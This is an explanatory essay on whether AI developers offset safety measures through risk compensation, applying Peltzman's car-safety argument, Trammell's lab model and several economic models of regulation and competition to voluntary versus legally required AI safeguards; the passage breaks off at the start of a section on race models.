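# Do AI Developers Offset Safety Measures Differently When the Law Requires Them?

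## The original argument and the question it raises for AI

Offsetting means taking more risk, or doing more of a risky activity, because a safety measure has made it safer. Road-safety researchers usually call this risk compensation and economists the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, the University of Chicago economist who published a study of American car-safety rules in 1975. Most of the familiar examples come from everyday life. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) mentions cyclists who take dangerous trails because they are wearing a helmet, and parents who watch an infant less closely in an anti-drowning bath seat.

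The same reasoning seems to apply to companies that build AI. A safeguard (any technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance or the harm of an AI failure or misuse) may make a company comfortable releasing a stronger model, or releasing it sooner. Companies used to adopt nearly all such safeguards by choice, but since 2025 laws have required some of them. Peltzman wrote about devices that the law required in cars whether or not buyers wanted them, which raises the question of whether his conclusion holds for safety measures in general or mainly for compulsory ones.

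### What Peltzman argued

In the mid to late 1960s, the US federal government required new cars to have a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a belt for every seat, a windshield that was harder to break through and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash (David Henderson, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Econlib). *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) reviewed engineers' estimates of how many lives such devices could save. It argued that economic theory gave reason to think the estimates were too high, because drivers would respond to the devices.

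Driving hard gets people where they are going sooner but raises their risk of injury. A seat belt and a padded dashboard reduce the harm a given crash does to the people inside the car. People tend to do more of something when its downside shrinks, so drivers go a little faster, follow the car in front more closely and take a few more chances at intersections. Economists call this combination of habits driving intensity. The car's occupants end up with some extra safety and some extra speed, while pedestrians and motorcyclists get no protection from the belt and have to share the road with a faster car.

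Peltzman concluded that the federal rules had not reduced road deaths, because more deaths outside cars offset the fewer deaths inside them. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, and others heavily criticized the statistics. In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and added that his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the effect. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with the first version of the theory, in 1970, and Peltzman with thinking it through.

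Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, points out that a lower price leads people to buy more but does not determine how much more. The argument therefore leaves open how much of the added protection drivers will offset by driving less safely. They could offset a tenth of it, all of it, or more than all of it. The claim that they offset all of it was an empirical finding about one set of rules in one country.

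### Why it might matter that the driver was unwilling

This mechanism does not require a law. Henderson gives an example from a family holiday in the early 1990s. He was driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter asked to unbuckle her seat belt and fetch a book from the back. Her parents agreed, and he slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done. This was offsetting in reverse, with the driver taking more care because a passenger had less protection, and the family made every decision themselves.

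Peltzman's case for thinking that compulsion matters starts from the point that regulation stops people from doing what they otherwise would, "but it doesn't take the basic incentive away", as he told Chicago Booth Review. Suppose two people are buying cars while seat belts are still an optional extra. One buys the belt after weighing its price and discomfort against the protection, with some idea of how she means to drive, so she gets the car she wanted. The other declines it because he prefers to keep the money and is content with his present mix of safety and speed. If a rule then puts the belt in his car anyway, he has more protection than he was willing to pay for, and driving faster is one way to turn the surplus into something he values. Peltzman made the point in terms of prices, arguing that regulation had plausibly cut the real cost of an accident further than market forces would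 have done. Cafe Hayek's *The Significance of the "Peltzman Effect"* (2006), a post on an economics blog, says more bluntly that Peltzman's importance lies in observing that making cars safer than people want will induce offsetting.

One difficulty with this is that willing buyers may offset too, and may even have bought the device in order to do so. Winston and colleagues argue that a driver deciding whether to pay for an airbag compares its cost with everything the airbag makes possible, including a quicker trip at the old level of risk. They studied drivers in the years before airbags became compulsory and found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have them, but that airbags had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They interpret this to mean that people who chose airbags used the added protection to drive faster.

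The other difficulty is that people turn down safety devices for different reasons. Someone who thinks seat belts work but cost too much will feel safer when the law requires them and can take more risks on the road, but someone who thinks belts are useless won't feel safer and has no reason to drive differently. AI companies could differ in the same way. A developer that considers a compulsory test useless will feel hardly any safer after passing it, though it may look for ways around the test.

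So the unwilling might offset more than the willing, less, or about the same, and simply comparing the two groups will not show which. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, stress that drivers sort themselves into safer and more dangerous driving according to attitudes to risk that researchers cannot observe. Economists call this selection. People who adopt a measure by choice already differ from those who must be made to adopt it, and the difference is easy to mistake for an effect of the law.

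### From drivers to developers

Writers on AI have already borrowed the seat-belt argument. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and from AUC, a standard measure of a classifier's accuracy. It warns that operators may respond to safety features by taking more risk, until they are back at the level they tolerate. Its comparison with cars does not distinguish between features that operators chose and features imposed on them. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works through the logic with AI laboratories in mind, but says in the comments that the aim is to make the reasoning easy to apply, not to argue that it applies in any particular domain.

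The analogy is imperfect because the rules of the 1960s applied to carmakers, while the people who offset were drivers. For drivers, the requirement was just a feature of the car they bought, and they could leave the belt unfastened. Washington State, for instance, did not make wearing one compulsory until 1986. An AI developer has both roles. It has to install the safeguard, and it also decides how capable the next model will be, when to release it and to whom. It knows what the rule cost and what the safeguard can and cannot do, and it has lawyers to advise it. A company that moves a release date forward because a safeguard is in place has therefore probably done so deliberately, whereas a driver who speeds up in a belted car may not notice doing so.

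Much of the harm from a bad release would also fall on people outside the company. Drivers have a reason to keep some of the added safety because they could be hurt in a crash themselves. A developer has its reputation, its legal liability and its staff's beliefs to consider, but these may not be as strong a motive.

### Three ways for a safeguard to disappoint

Offsetting is only one possible reason a safety rule achieves less than intended. Suppose a law requires filters that block requests for help with weapons. A developer is offsetting if it installs working filters but takes on more risk because it trusts them, in this case by releasing to the general public a more capable model that it would otherwise have limited to a few vetted customers.

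Crowding out means doing less safety work because someone else supplies it or a rule covers it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of one company that provides a general-purpose AI system and several firms that build products on it. Each firm has a target level of safety for its product and pays only for the part the provider has not already covered. A rule that makes the provider invest more therefore lets the firms invest less, or nothing if the provider covers the whole amount. This can happen without any firm releasing a riskier product, because the provider's investment replaces the firm's own.

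Evasion means escaping the requirement, either by staying outside its scope or by complying only on paper. Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could avoid such a threshold. The developer trains a large model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and uses it to teach a second model. This technique, called knowledge distillation, can pass on much of the first model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The developer then markets the second model, which falls below the threshold. Whether this works depends a good deal on how thoroughly regulators check the reported computation and whether they look for unreleased models. Formal models of AI regulation tend to leave out evasion. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, for example,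 assumes perfect enforcement.

The three can look identical to an outside observer. Suppose a class of AI models causes 100 harmful incidents a year, and a new law requires a safeguard that would halve that number if nothing else changed. A year later, the count is 80 instead of 50.

- Offsetting would produce that figure if developers, relying on the safeguard, had allowed 60 percent more use of their models. Each use is half as dangerous as before, and there are many more uses.
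- Crowding out would produce it if use had stayed level while developers dropped other checks that the law does not mention, leaving each use 60 percent more dangerous than the safeguard alone would have made it.
- Evasion would produce it if 60 percent of use took place on models outside the law. Those go on causing 60 incidents, and the remainder, with the safeguard, cause 20.

A regulator who sees only the 80 cannot tell which of these has happened, and would want to respond differently to each. Evasion calls for better verification or a better-drawn threshold, while crowding out may call for a wider list of duties. It is less clear that offsetting is a problem. Henderson argued at Peltzman's workshop that faster driving is itself a benefit because it saves time, and by the same argument people presumably benefit from using an AI model 60 percent more. But those who benefit and those who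 suffer the incidents may be different people, as the drivers and pedestrians were.

The categories also overlap in practice. A developer that drops its own tests because the law now requires an official one, and uses the time saved to ship a month earlier, fits two of them. To separate them, an investigator needs information that incident counts don't include: how much people use the models, what other safety work the developer has kept up, and which models the law covers.

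### When a requirement binds

All of this assumes that the law changed something. Lawyers call a rule binding when breaking it carries a penalty, but the sense that matters for offsetting is the narrower one economists use, in which a requirement is binding when it sets a minimum above what the actor would have done anyway. If a developer already spends ten weeks testing each model, a law requiring five weeks doesn't change its behaviour, but one requiring fifteen does. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows formally that investment stays the same when the legal minimum for the finished product is no higher than the level firms would reach without it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also models regulation as a minimum safety standard backed by strict penalties. It finds that suitable standards for both the maker of a general-purpose model and the specialists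 who adapt it can improve safety and performance together, because the rule serves as a commitment that neither side can quietly drop.

A rule can bind one company and not another, just as the seat belt rule changed nothing for buyers who would have paid for belts anyway. It can also stop binding once companies would meet its requirements without it. Peltzman (2007), in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, argues that unregulated progress often brings about what a regulation was meant to achieve, only more slowly and quietly. A rule can also start to bind later. A developer that normally tests for ten weeks may want to cut that to three when a rival is about to release, and a five-week minimum that previously had no effect would then make it test for two weeks longer than it wants.

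### From pledges to laws

AI safeguards went from voluntary to legally required within about three years. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing models before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which are a developer's written policies on the risks it tests for and the safeguards it applies before release. Neither document carried a legal penalty. The European Union's AI Act then began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

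A before-and-after comparison based on this history can easily mislead. Some of the new duties, such as publishing a safety framework, cover things that the leading companies had already promised to do. For a company that was keeping its promise, such a duty is not binding in the economist's sense, and if its behaviour stays the same afterwards, we can't infer how it would respond to a stricter rule.

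The question for AI then has two parts. The first is whether a developer offsets more of a safeguard's protection, through greater speed, capability or exposure, when the law requires the safeguard than when the developer chose it. The second is how the developer offsets it. A company can offset a voluntary safeguard openly, and can weaken the safeguard itself if it becomes a nuisance. Weakening a legally required safeguard carries a penalty, so the company has to offset it in ways the rule doesn't cover, perhaps by releasing models earlier, widening access, or keeping more powerful models for internal use. The total offset might stay the same while the risk moves to a place where fewer people are looking.

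## Economic theory of the willing and the unwilling adopter

Economists usually treat offsetting as a trade-off between safety and speed. Peltzman applied this framework to car regulation, W. Kip Viscusi extended it in 1984, and Winston and colleagues illustrated it with a diagram about airbags. One axis shows driving intensity and the other shows safety, measured as the probability of avoiding injury. The line of combinations available to the driver slopes downward because driving harder reduces safety. The driver starts at point A, the combination he likes best.

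An airbag shifts the line outward, since at any given intensity the driver is now less likely to get hurt. Winston and colleagues mark four points where he might settle:

- At B he drives exactly as before and takes the whole benefit as safety.
- At D he drives somewhat harder but is still safer than he was at A.
- At C he drives so much harder that he is only as safe as he was at A.
- At E he drives harder still and is less safe than he was without the airbag.

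A driver does not offset at B, offsets partially at D, completely at C and more than completely at E. Winston and colleagues conclude that theory cannot predict which point a driver will choose.

A sensible driver can end up at point E. An airbag helps little at very low speeds and a great deal in a high-speed crash, so the new line is flatter as well as higher. Each increase in speed now reduces safety by less than it used to, and a driver who cares a lot about speed may drive so much faster that he ends up less safe than before. A device that gave the same extra protection at every speed would leave this trade-off unchanged, and a driver who valued both speed and safety would then take some of the benefit in each form.

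Whether drivers offset a safety device also depends on what the device does. *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety* (Hoy, Huang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes devices that make a crash less harmful, such as airbags, from devices that make a crash less likely, such as lane-departure warnings. In the model, each driver weighs the expected loss from a crash against the effort of driving carefully. Airbags always reduce care because the driver has less to lose. A device that makes crashes less likely reduces care only if it substitutes for care. A lane warning probably does, since it lets a tired driver pay less attention to the road. Better brakes may give drivers a reason to be more careful if the brakes are most useful to someone who is alert.

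AI safeguards presumably include some that can replace a reviewer's attention, such as automatic filters, and some that can make it more valuable, such as tools that show where a model is misbehaving.

In the formula that Winston and colleagues use, a driver's expected well-being is his income plus the value of driving fast, minus the expected cost of injury and the price of the airbag if he has one. The price is the same at any speed, so it doesn't affect how fast he should drive once the airbag is in the car. If two drivers have the same tastes and both have airbags, they will choose the same speed, even if one bought the airbag willingly and the other has it only because of the law.

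### An AI laboratory in place of the driver

Trammell published a model applying this reasoning to AI in May 2024. People outside a lab do some amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which represents how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys it, or both. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe straight away or is safe. The probability that it is safe is e^(-C/S), which falls as C increases and rises as S increases.

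A catastrophe is worth zero to the lab and survival is worth C + k. The constant k is how much better the lab considers life without the AI than the catastrophe. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise

e^(-C/S) × (C + k).

Per unit, a small increase in C raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops raising C when these proportions are equal, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the lab builds nothing.

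Suppose that k is 1 and that outsiders double their safety work from 2 to 4.

| Safety work (S) | Capability (C) | Probability of survival | Expected payoff to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, the lab's choice | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3, the lab's choice | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1, held fixed | 0.78 | 1.56 |

If the lab kept capability at 1, the safety work would raise the probability of survival from 0.61 to 0.78. Instead, the lab raises capability to 3 and the probability falls to 0.47, so the safety work has made a catastrophe more likely. This is point E in the driver's diagram. The move is in the lab's interest because its expected payoff is higher at 3 than at 1.

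This happens because safety work reduces how much each unit of capability lowers survival. With twice the safety work, the lab could double C to 2 and keep survival at 0.61. But it chooses C so that C + k equals S, so C + k doubles from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3.

The result therefore depends on k. If k is zero, the lab considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, and the probability of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Safety work helps only if the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe, as it does when k is −1. In that case, safety work raises the probability of survival from 0.22 to 0.29 in the same example. Trammell regards a positive k as more typical.

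The example of aeroplanes makes it less strange that safety improvements can backfire. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer planes would crash than do now. Early safety improvements increased the number of crashes by making flying worthwhile.

Later improvements made each flight much safer, which Trammell explains by an upper limit on C. Flying a plane as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so airlines gain almost nothing by offsetting further safety improvements. In the model, safety work lowers survival until C reaches its maximum and raises it after that. With k at 1 and a maximum C of 3, the lab reaches the limit when S is 4, where survival is 0.47. Raising S to 8 can't induce any more capability, so survival climbs to 0.69.

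Trammell expects that offsetting is usually only partial in practice. Most safety measures that researchers have studied seem to do at least some good, probably because people are often already close to the limit and because they take time to respond. If safety measures usually backfired, most safety work in other fields would have been harmful, which is hard to believe.

How far this applies to AI depends on how much developers are holding back. One commenter on Trammell's post replied that there was no "meaningful restraint" at the time. If companies are already developing AI about as fast as they can, C is at its limit and safety work simply makes everyone safer. Trammell largely agreed that this was the case in 2024 but thought there was a good chance it would change. Once developers can build systems that offer enormous benefits but carry serious risk, fear of that risk may keep them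 well below what they could build, and a new safeguard would then let them go further.

So offsetting becomes a larger concern as developers become more cautious, because a company that never delays releases for safety has no delay to shorten when a safeguard makes it feel safe.

*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone chooses to take more risk. It compares AI development to a climber who will fall at some point. Chalk for her hands lets her get higher first, so she falls further. In the same way, a safety measure could postpone an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful. The argument assumes that a failure is coming and that the measure only delays it. It also stops applying once the climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, because climbing further can't make the outcome worse.

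### What compulsion could change

Trammell's formula has no term for who supplied the safety work. If S rises from 2 to 4, the lab moves from 1 to 3 whether the extra safety came from academics, its own staff or a regulator's order. The same was true of the driver and the airbag. Being forced to adopt a measure therefore makes no difference in itself, so a law can change the proportion a developer offsets only if it also changes something else.

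This weakens the case that Peltzman's unwilling driver is special, since a willing buyer with the same tastes would offset just as much. But even if each driver or developer offsets the same proportion as before, a binding requirement increases total offsetting because it gives them more protection to offset.

A legal requirement could change that proportion in at least six ways, depending on who adopts the measure, what it costs, whether rivals must adopt it too, whether the law also limits capability, what developers believe about the measure, and how they feel about being ordered to use it. This list is an analysis based on models of drivers, patients and AI companies, not a finding, and the directions of effect given below are predictions.

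### Who adopts the measure

The people who volunteer for a measure may be those who expect it to change their behaviour most. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues call this selection on moral hazard (*Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, 2013). Moral hazard here means the extra medical care people use because they are insured. Other things being equal, someone who would see the doctor much more often with generous insurance gets more out of it and so is willing to pay more for it.

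The study used data on employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium producer, where new union contracts changed the insurance options of different groups of workers at different times. Einav and colleagues estimated how strongly workers' spending responded to their insurance. They then simulated a choice between a plan with no deductible, the amount patients pay before the insurance begins to cover their bills, and a plan with a deductible of $3,000 for a family.

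Moving every employee from full insurance to the high-deductible plan would cut medical spending by about $350 per employee. But if prices led only a tenth of employees to choose the high deductible, their spending would fall by just over $130 each. Moving the other nine-tenths would therefore cut their spending by an average of about $370 each. So if the employer forced full insurance on the reluctant tenth, their spending would rise by only about a third as much as full insurance raises the spending of those who wanted it.

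Trammell's model can produce the same pattern. Suppose two labs each have k = 1, S = 2 and C = 1. The first can expand, but the second has reached the limit of what it can build or sell. A safeguard that raises S to 4 adds 0.68 to the first lab's expected payoff, because that lab can raise its capability, C, to 3, but adds only 0.34 to the second lab's. If the safeguard costs 0.5 in the same units, the first lab adopts it voluntarily and the second adopts it only if required to. With the safeguard in place, the probability of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47 at the first lab and rises from 0.61 to 0.78 at the second.

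By this reasoning, developers would offset less of a compulsory safeguard than of a voluntary one. But the labs in the example differ only in their room to expand, whereas real adopters also differ in other ways. Einav and colleagues stress that theory alone does not determine the direction, because willingness to pay for insurance also depends on people's health and their attitude to risk. In their data, workers' expected response affected their choice of plan about as much as their expected health did.

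Volunteers may also be more cautious to begin with. Afoakwah, Byrnes and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for selection bias and moral hazard in private health insurance*, studied Australians who had been in hospital with heart disease. Those who bought private insurance were more averse to risk, had fewer other illnesses and made less use of services that the insurance did not cover. Despite their caution, they also showed moral hazard. Drivers who choose protection may be more or less cautious than others. In the model of Hoy and colleagues, people who find careful driving a burden buy more protection against injury, whereas Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy airbags.

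Trammell's formula implies that a more cautious developer keeps less of the benefit of additional safety work as safety. A lab with a high k is cautious because it has a lot to lose. It starts with a higher chance of survival than a less cautious lab, but additional safety work lowers that chance, because the lab had been holding back and now has less reason to. Trammell's lab values survival only for what it can enjoy afterwards, so a developer that valued safety for its own sake might behave differently.

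### What the measure costs

The lab in Trammell's model gets its safety work for free. Real developers usually have to pay for safeguards, and the cost can limit what they do next. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand for it has usually exceeded supply, so computing power used for required safety tests is unavailable for training a stronger model.

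Developers that adopt safeguards voluntarily also pay for them, but they can choose ones that are cheap or that improve the product, while a law can require expensive ones. The cost of safeguards should therefore limit offsetting more when the law requires them, provided that the cost falls on the risky activity. A check that adds to the cost of every training run or every use of the model gives the developer a reason to slow down, but a one-off fee does not, just as the price of an airbag gives a driver no reason to drive more slowly.

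The outcome also depends on what the developer cuts to free resources for the safeguard. If it takes the computing power from customers, fewer people use its current models while work on the next one continues as before.

How much a lab can offset also depends on how the government brings about the safety work. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise investment in safety but reduce the profit from adopting AI, which may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profit. A subsidized lab gets the added protection without the added cost, so it is close to the lab in Trammell's example and has the most room to offset.

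### Whether rivals must adopt it too

A developer may fall behind if it adopts a slow or expensive safeguard and its competitors don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for additional testing and risks losing customers to less careful competitors. That company has a reason to recover the lost time elsewhere, perhaps by shortening other work or releasing to more people at once. If a law imposes the same delay on every developer, that reason largely disappears, which should reduce offsetting.

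Companies still compete, however, and now they all do so with safer products. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs and finds that they offset part of a compulsory increase in safety research by racing faster. A law that binds only some developers also leaves them in much the same position as voluntary adopters, because their rivals don't bear the cost.

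### Whether the law also limits capability

A law can prevent offsetting most directly by limiting what developers would otherwise increase. Trammell suggests policies that raise S and cap C together. In the example with k at 1, a law that doubles safety work and holds C at 1 raises survival to 0.78. If the cap is 2, survival stays at 0.61. If the cap is between 2 and 3, survival is lower than it was before the law.

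A company can lift a cap it has imposed on itself when a rival gets ahead. A legal cap is harder to escape, so this channel favours compulsion if the law includes a cap. But governments often require a safeguard without limiting capability. C covers both how capable a model is and how widely people use it. If the law limits only the size of a training run, a developer can still release the model to more users or connect it to more systems.

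*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two kinds of limit in a model of a single lab. One fixes how the lab divides its computing power, for example by reserving minimum shares for customers and for safety research, and this determines how fast capability can grow. If safety research then works better than expected, the lab can't use the improvement to speed up, so the whole improvement lowers risk.

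The other limit is a legal ceiling on the monthly chance of a catastrophe. The lab slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling, so it can develop faster when safety research works better. In Gan's numerical scenario, development falls up to 25 months behind full speed if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and up to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

The slower development that fixed shares cause helps only if safety researchers use the extra time well. In the same scenario, fixed shares lengthen an 18-month period of rapid development to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because people live with dangerous models for longer.

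Recent policy includes safety measures without either kind of limit. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

### What developers believe about it

Developers respond to the protection they think they have. Suppose again that a safeguard raises S from 2 to 4 and that k is 1. A lab that considers the safeguard worthless still acts as if S were 2, so it leaves C at 1 and survival rises to 0.78. A lab that judges the safeguard correctly raises C to 3, and survival falls to 0.47. A lab that thinks the safeguard adds twice as much as it does acts as if S were 6, so it raises C to 5 and survival falls to 0.29.

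For this reason Trammell recommends, other things being equal, safety work that people underestimate.

Companies that adopt a safeguard voluntarily have usually concluded that it works, although some may want it mainly for publicity. A law also binds sceptics, who have less reason to offset a safeguard they doubt, so average offsetting should be lower. Offsetting could instead be higher if the law comes with official approval. A developer that has passed a government test may treat the result as proof that its model is safe, and so may its customers and investors, even if the test covers only a few dangers.

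### How people react to being ordered

Legal requirements can also reduce motivation. Engineers who used to look for problems because they thought it was important may do only what the checklist requires once the law prescribes one. Experiments on motivation can test whether people react this way. A loss of motivation would matter to a company because it depends on its employees, who often know things about a model that no test will reveal.

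The immediate result would be crowding out, which can make offsetting worse if managers don't notice it. Suppose the law adds 2 units of safety work to the existing 2, but discouraged staff contribute 1 unit less, so S is 3. Managers who know this set C at 2, and survival is 0.51. Managers who overlook the lost unit believe S is 4 and set C at 3, and survival falls to 0.37.

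## Models of AI competition under rules and under pledges

Trammell's model has a single lab with no customers or competitors. Real developers sell AI models to other companies, which build products on them, and compete with rivals that may not face the same rules. A legal requirement matters in both relationships because other companies can rely on a safeguard that the law requires.

### A developer and the company that builds on its model

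In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one company, both or neither. The developer then pays to bring the system up to some safety level, which the specialist can raise but not lower. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

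Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, the developer supplies 1 unit, because any more would add more to its cost than to its half of the revenue. The specialist adds 1 unit for the same reason, so the finished product has 2 units.

| Legal minimum | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Safety of product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
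|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 for the developer | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 for the developer, 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 1.6, which is below the current level of 2. The developer can then contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must reach 1.6 regardless. The developer loses 0.8 in revenue but saves 1 in costs. The specialist provides all the safety and still makes a small profit, so it stays in business, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

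This is crowding out, and it depends on the rule being binding. If the specialist had only promised to reach 1.6, the developer could not safely stop its own safety work. If the developer supplied no safety, the specialist would do best to break its promise and add only 1 unit, leaving the developer with a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The developer would therefore keep supplying 1 unit, and the product's safety would stay at 2.

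In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. Below 1.5, the developer keeps working because it would lose too much revenue by stopping. Above 2, the law raises safety, but the developer leaves the specialist with almost all the work and none of the profit. At a minimum of 2.4, the developer supplies only about 0.2 and the specialist breaks even.

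The example fixes the revenue share at one half, whereas the companies in the paper bargain over it before they start work. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, whenever both companies get part of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire. The range of harmful minimums is narrower when the specialist's share is larger. In a numerical example with one developer and three specialists, a minimum for the specialists lowered safety in two of the three products and in all three combined.

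Minimums for both companies can raise both safety and profits. Both companies would earn more if the developer supplied 1.2 and the specialist brought the product to 2.4, but the developer can't trust the specialist to do its part. Once the developer had supplied 1.2, the specialist would earn 3.4 by stopping at 2.2 and only 3.36 by going on to 2.4. Stopping at 2.2 would leave the developer with 2.96, less than it earns with no agreement, so the developer would not supply 1.2. A law that holds both companies to their parts solves this problem, which Laufer and colleagues suggest is one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

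How well this describes AI companies depends on the kind of safety. Customers will pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, so a developer has a commercial reason to reduce mistakes and could cut back if a law made its customers responsible for doing so. Customers have much less reason to pay for an AI system that refuses to help strangers build weapons. If they paid nothing for that kind of safety, neither company in the model would supply any without a rule, so a weak rule could not lead them to cut back.

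In the model, the specialist can also make up for whatever the developer leaves out, at the same cost. A small company that rents access to a large AI model may be unable to do this, and adapting an AI model could weaken its safeguards. Large developers also sell their own finished products, such as chatbots, and for those they have nobody to pass the work to.

The simple form of the model doesn't cover offsetting, because the companies choose only their level of safety. In a fuller version, they also choose performance. If the law then regulates only the specialist, the developer puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the specialist. A rule for one company can thus push another towards capability without making it more willing to take risks.

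### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

Unlike business partners, competitors each gain when the other is slow. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of teams racing for a large prize. Each team can follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them makes a team faster by a factor *s* but risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

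In this example, *s* = 1.5, so a careless team works 50% faster than a careful one. The table shows a team's expected earnings, as a share of the prize, over the time a careful team needs to finish. It leaves out the small costs and profits along the way.

| Risk of disaster | Both teams careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
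| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The careful rival in the last column earns nothing. Payoffs can exceed 1 because a fast team finishes early and could go on to the next race.

These figures come from three zones:

- If the risk is below 1 − 1/*s*, or about 0.33, the teams earn more when both are careless than when both are careful, and they are careless.
- Between 0.33 and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 0.78, both would earn more if both were careful, but competition drives them towards carelessness. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
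- Above 0.78, carelessness is so dangerous that teams are careful without any rule.

The boundaries of the dilemma zone depend on how much time precautions take. If skipping them made a team only 10 percent faster, the zone would run from about 0.09 to 0.70.

A regulator could penalise all careless conduct, which in the model means slowing the careless team down. A strong penalty makes teams careful in the dilemma zone, as intended, but it also makes them careful in the low-risk zone, where they would have earned more by moving fast. A weaker penalty does less harm in the low-risk zone but also works less well in the dilemma zone. The regulator could in principle apply the penalty only where it helps, but that requires knowing how risky a technology is before people have used it much.

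In the paper's alternative, each team may offer before the race to pledge to take precautions, and the pledge takes effect only if both teams agree. Either the rival or an outside institution penalizes a team that pledges and then skips precautions, but not a team that refused to pledge. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

Fast teams that refused to pledge took over when the risk was low. At moderate risk, the most successful teams were those that pledged, kept their word and punished rivals that broke theirs. They did well because they take precautions only with others that have pledged. As the table shows, at a risk of 0.6 a team that refuses to pledge earns 0.30 against them, instead of the 0.60 it would earn against a rival that was always careful. Two teams that pledge earn 0.50 each. At a risk of 0.2, two teams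 that refuse earn 0.60 each, so neither has a reason to pledge.

Teams in the model choose whether to pledge, but those that do face a penalty for breaking the pledge, and the result depends on that penalty. When punishing a pledge-breaker harmed the punisher just as much, some teams began to pledge and then skip precautions. The White House and Seoul commitments had no legal penalty, so the model provides no evidence that such promises work. Its pledges are closer to a contract, or to a law that punishes companies for breaking safety policies they wrote themselves.

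Other features of the model fit AI developers poorly. Each team faces one rival and can tell whether that rival has pledged, whereas a frontier developer has several competitors and can't see much of what they do in private. In the model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. If it also did outsiders as much harm as the prize is worth, the top of the low-risk zone would fall from 0.33 to about 0.17, according to a simple extension of the formula. Much of what counts as overregulation in the model would then be sensible caution.

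A careful team in this model also works at a fixed speed. It can't respond to its precautions by speeding up, so the model can show whether companies will adopt a safeguard but not how much of its benefit they will offset.

### Safety improvements that reach every rival

Models of races in which safety affects speed are more directly relevant to offsetting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a dangerous new technology. Each state learns more over time. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A disaster hurts both states, and each also suffers a loss if the other wins. The size of that loss is called enmity.

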